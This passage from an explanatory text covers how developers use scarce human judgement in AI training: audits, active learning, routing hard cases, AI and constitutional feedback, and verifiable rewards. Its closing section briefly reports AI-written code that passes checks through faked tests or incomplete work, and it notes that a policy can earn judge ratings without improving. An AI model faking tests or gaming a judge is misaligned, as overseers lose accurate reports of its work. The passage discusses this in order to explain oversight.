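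Auditing a sample takes far less time than reading everything. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the audits may also affect work outside the sample. But the scheme is still a proposal, and people who understand a system can miss a fault in it.

### Choosing which labels to buy

If people can supply only a few labels, a developer should ask for the ones that will teach the model most, which is called active learning. Suppose the reward model estimates the chance that the pharmacist will prefer the first of two drafts. If the estimate is 95%, her answer carries about 0.29 bits on average. If it is 50%, her answer carries up to 1 bit, more than three times as much information for the same effort.

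That calculation assumes that annotators can see the difference between the drafts. If they can't, their labels on the pair are random, and collecting more won't show which draft is better. Xing points out that choosing better questions is no substitute for attention. Active learning also tends to skip pairs that the model is confidently wrong about.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding such mistakes. People first verify a set of comparisons, and the developers test the reward model on it. For every pair the model gets wrong, the software finds eight similar pairs in a large unverified collection and sends them for labelling. For a pair the model gets right, the number falls as the model's confidence rises, from four at 60% confidence to one at 90%. The method depends on a good verified set, because the software can't search for pairs similar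 to a mistake that no verified pair has revealed.

Active learning is also less useful when a model can label everything cheaply. In the TikTok project, 530 actively chosen human labels cost $44 and a full set of 3,800 cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28. Active learning is therefore most useful when a model's labels are not good enough, or when only a few people can answer.

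### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another way to save time is to let a model handle most cases and send the rest to a person. In *ACT as Human*, one model labels images, a second pass checks the labels, and people correct the most doubtful 10%. For 50,000 images, the estimated cost is $600, compared with $4,000 for people alone. People still account for $400 of the $600, so a cheaper model would save little more. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a similar division of labour that reached the same target accuracy as fully manual labelling at a substantially lower cost.

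The same idea helps with the million daily tasks. Suppose 1,000 of them are faulty, the company can review 10,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty tasks they check. A random sample would contain about ten faulty tasks, and reviewers would catch about eight. If reviewers instead check the 10,000 tasks that a program scores as riskiest, and 600 of those are faulty, they would catch 480.

The other 400 faulty tasks would go out without human review, and the company would not know how many there were. To find out, it would have to review some of the tasks that the program marks as safe. Even then, a random sample of 1,000 such tasks would include a faulty one only about a third of the time. Routing works well only for faults the program can detect, and the faults that need a person may be the ones it misses.

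Staff numbers also affect the cut-off. Wang and colleagues, who modelled several agents sharing one manager, mention that OpenTable can adjust the rules for passing customer-service cases to staff when staffing is tight. This shortens the queue, but it also makes the amount of human oversight depend on how many staff are working that day.

Developers can combine routing with active learning to build very large datasets. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people verified comparisons under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants but were responsible for the final judgement. Language models were then given similar human-verified examples and labelled more pairs. The last stage used no human annotators and filtered tens of millions of pairs from public datasets down to 26 million.

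A reward model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on the resulting data, averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues tested parts of the method separately and report that both the human labels and the annotation protocol contributed to the results. A few careful judgements can evidently guide many automatic ones, but any systematic mistake in the careful judgements will spread to the automatic ones too.

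### Feedback from a model

AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a model that compares the outputs. Lambert's *Lecture 7* explains that AI-generated data became useful for post-training only with models of about GPT-4's quality, because earlier ones were too unreliable. The Manning edition of his textbook gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than a model's. Taking a vote over repeated labels therefore helps less when a model supplies them.

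Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-made training data bought for the same amount of money. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each to be helpful and to summarise, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. For the AI-made data, one model wrote conversations and pairs of replies, and another compared each pair 32 times and took a majority vote. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of data, plus $13,000 in a further test with human data. Another language model then judged how often the trained models' replies were better than reference replies.

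Human data never did better than AI-made data at the same cost. The gains from AI-made data came mostly from the first few hundred dollars spent, then levelled off. The same money bought only a few hundred human examples, which barely changed the models or made them worse. One model's success rate at summarising fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples, then rose to 52% after 10,000.

With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models became more helpful than they had with any amount of AI-made data. None of the three summarised better with the human data than it had at its best with AI-made data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best results were 59% with human data and 72% with AI-made data. Splitting the money between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

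The comparison is useful for a small team on a budget, but it favours AI-made data in some ways. A language model did the final judging, and it may have similar biases to the model that chose the training examples. The price of the AI-made data also leaves out the cost of building the models that wrote and judged it. The prices for human data are estimates of what similar data would cost today, and one of the human datasets was much less useful than another.

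The researchers also checked the final judge against two of themselves on 50 comparisons per task:

| | Helpfulness | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| The two people agree | 80% | 60% |
| Judge agrees with the first person | 72% | 78% |
| Judge agrees with the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other, though 50 comparisons is a small sample. The model that labelled the training data was far more consistent with itself. On average, about 90% of its 32 votes on a pair matched the majority, a consistency that a developer could easily mistake for accuracy.

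Other comparisons favour people. In *MM-RLHF*, GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses about images, although that model is now old. For search, *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation* reports that human labels gave the best results on the kind of questions those labels covered, and the much cheaper AI labels came second. Lambert describes the evidence on preference data as mixed. AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic work, yet leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

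With AI feedback, people still choose the judge model, write its instructions, and compare its judgements with those of careful human raters, especially on cases where it might be biased. Without fresh human labels, nobody can tell whether the policy is improving or only getting higher ratings from the judge.

### Written principles

In constitutional training, people write down the principles that guide AI feedback, such as "state every condition that limits a piece of medical advice". In the usual version, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using a principle, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten replies. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of new replies, and those comparisons supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

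The main advantage of AI feedback guided by principles is that developers can change the standard quickly. Manning's *Alignment through principles* presents the method as a response to the shortage of human labels, since a new product or policy may require new ones. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used, 33,000 new human comparisons would cost about $43,000, while the same number made by an AI would cost about $340. Developers could also run the AI comparisons again the next day if the new principle turned out badly.

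The human work moves from thousands of small judgements to a few large ones. People have to decide what the principles are and which should take priority when "be brief" conflicts with "state every condition". They also need to test how the model interprets them. If the judge takes "every condition" to include remote possibilities, it may reward replies in which the kidney exception is hard to find among twenty warnings. One misread sentence then biases every comparison in the same direction, whereas careless annotators would at least have made different mistakes. The public can criticise the principles, unlike annotators' private habits, but the judge's own habits still affect the comparisons.

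### Rewards that software can check

With verifiable rewards, software judges the attempts at very little cost. People contribute earlier, by writing problems, answers and tests or checking those that models have written. A test that takes an hour to write can score millions of attempts, far more than any human reviewer could.

The limit is what software can check. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A program can check that each sentence starts correctly but not whether the poem is good. Likewise, software could add up the allocations in the hospital's shortage plan but not check whether the pharmacist would think the plan fair.

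Work can pass a check and still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete work and faked tests among the known problems with AI-written code. People therefore still have to read a sample of the passing solutions and revise the tests when they find one that should have failed. This is a much smaller job than reviewing a million tasks, but the reviewers must understand the work well enough to notice when a perfect score is wrong.
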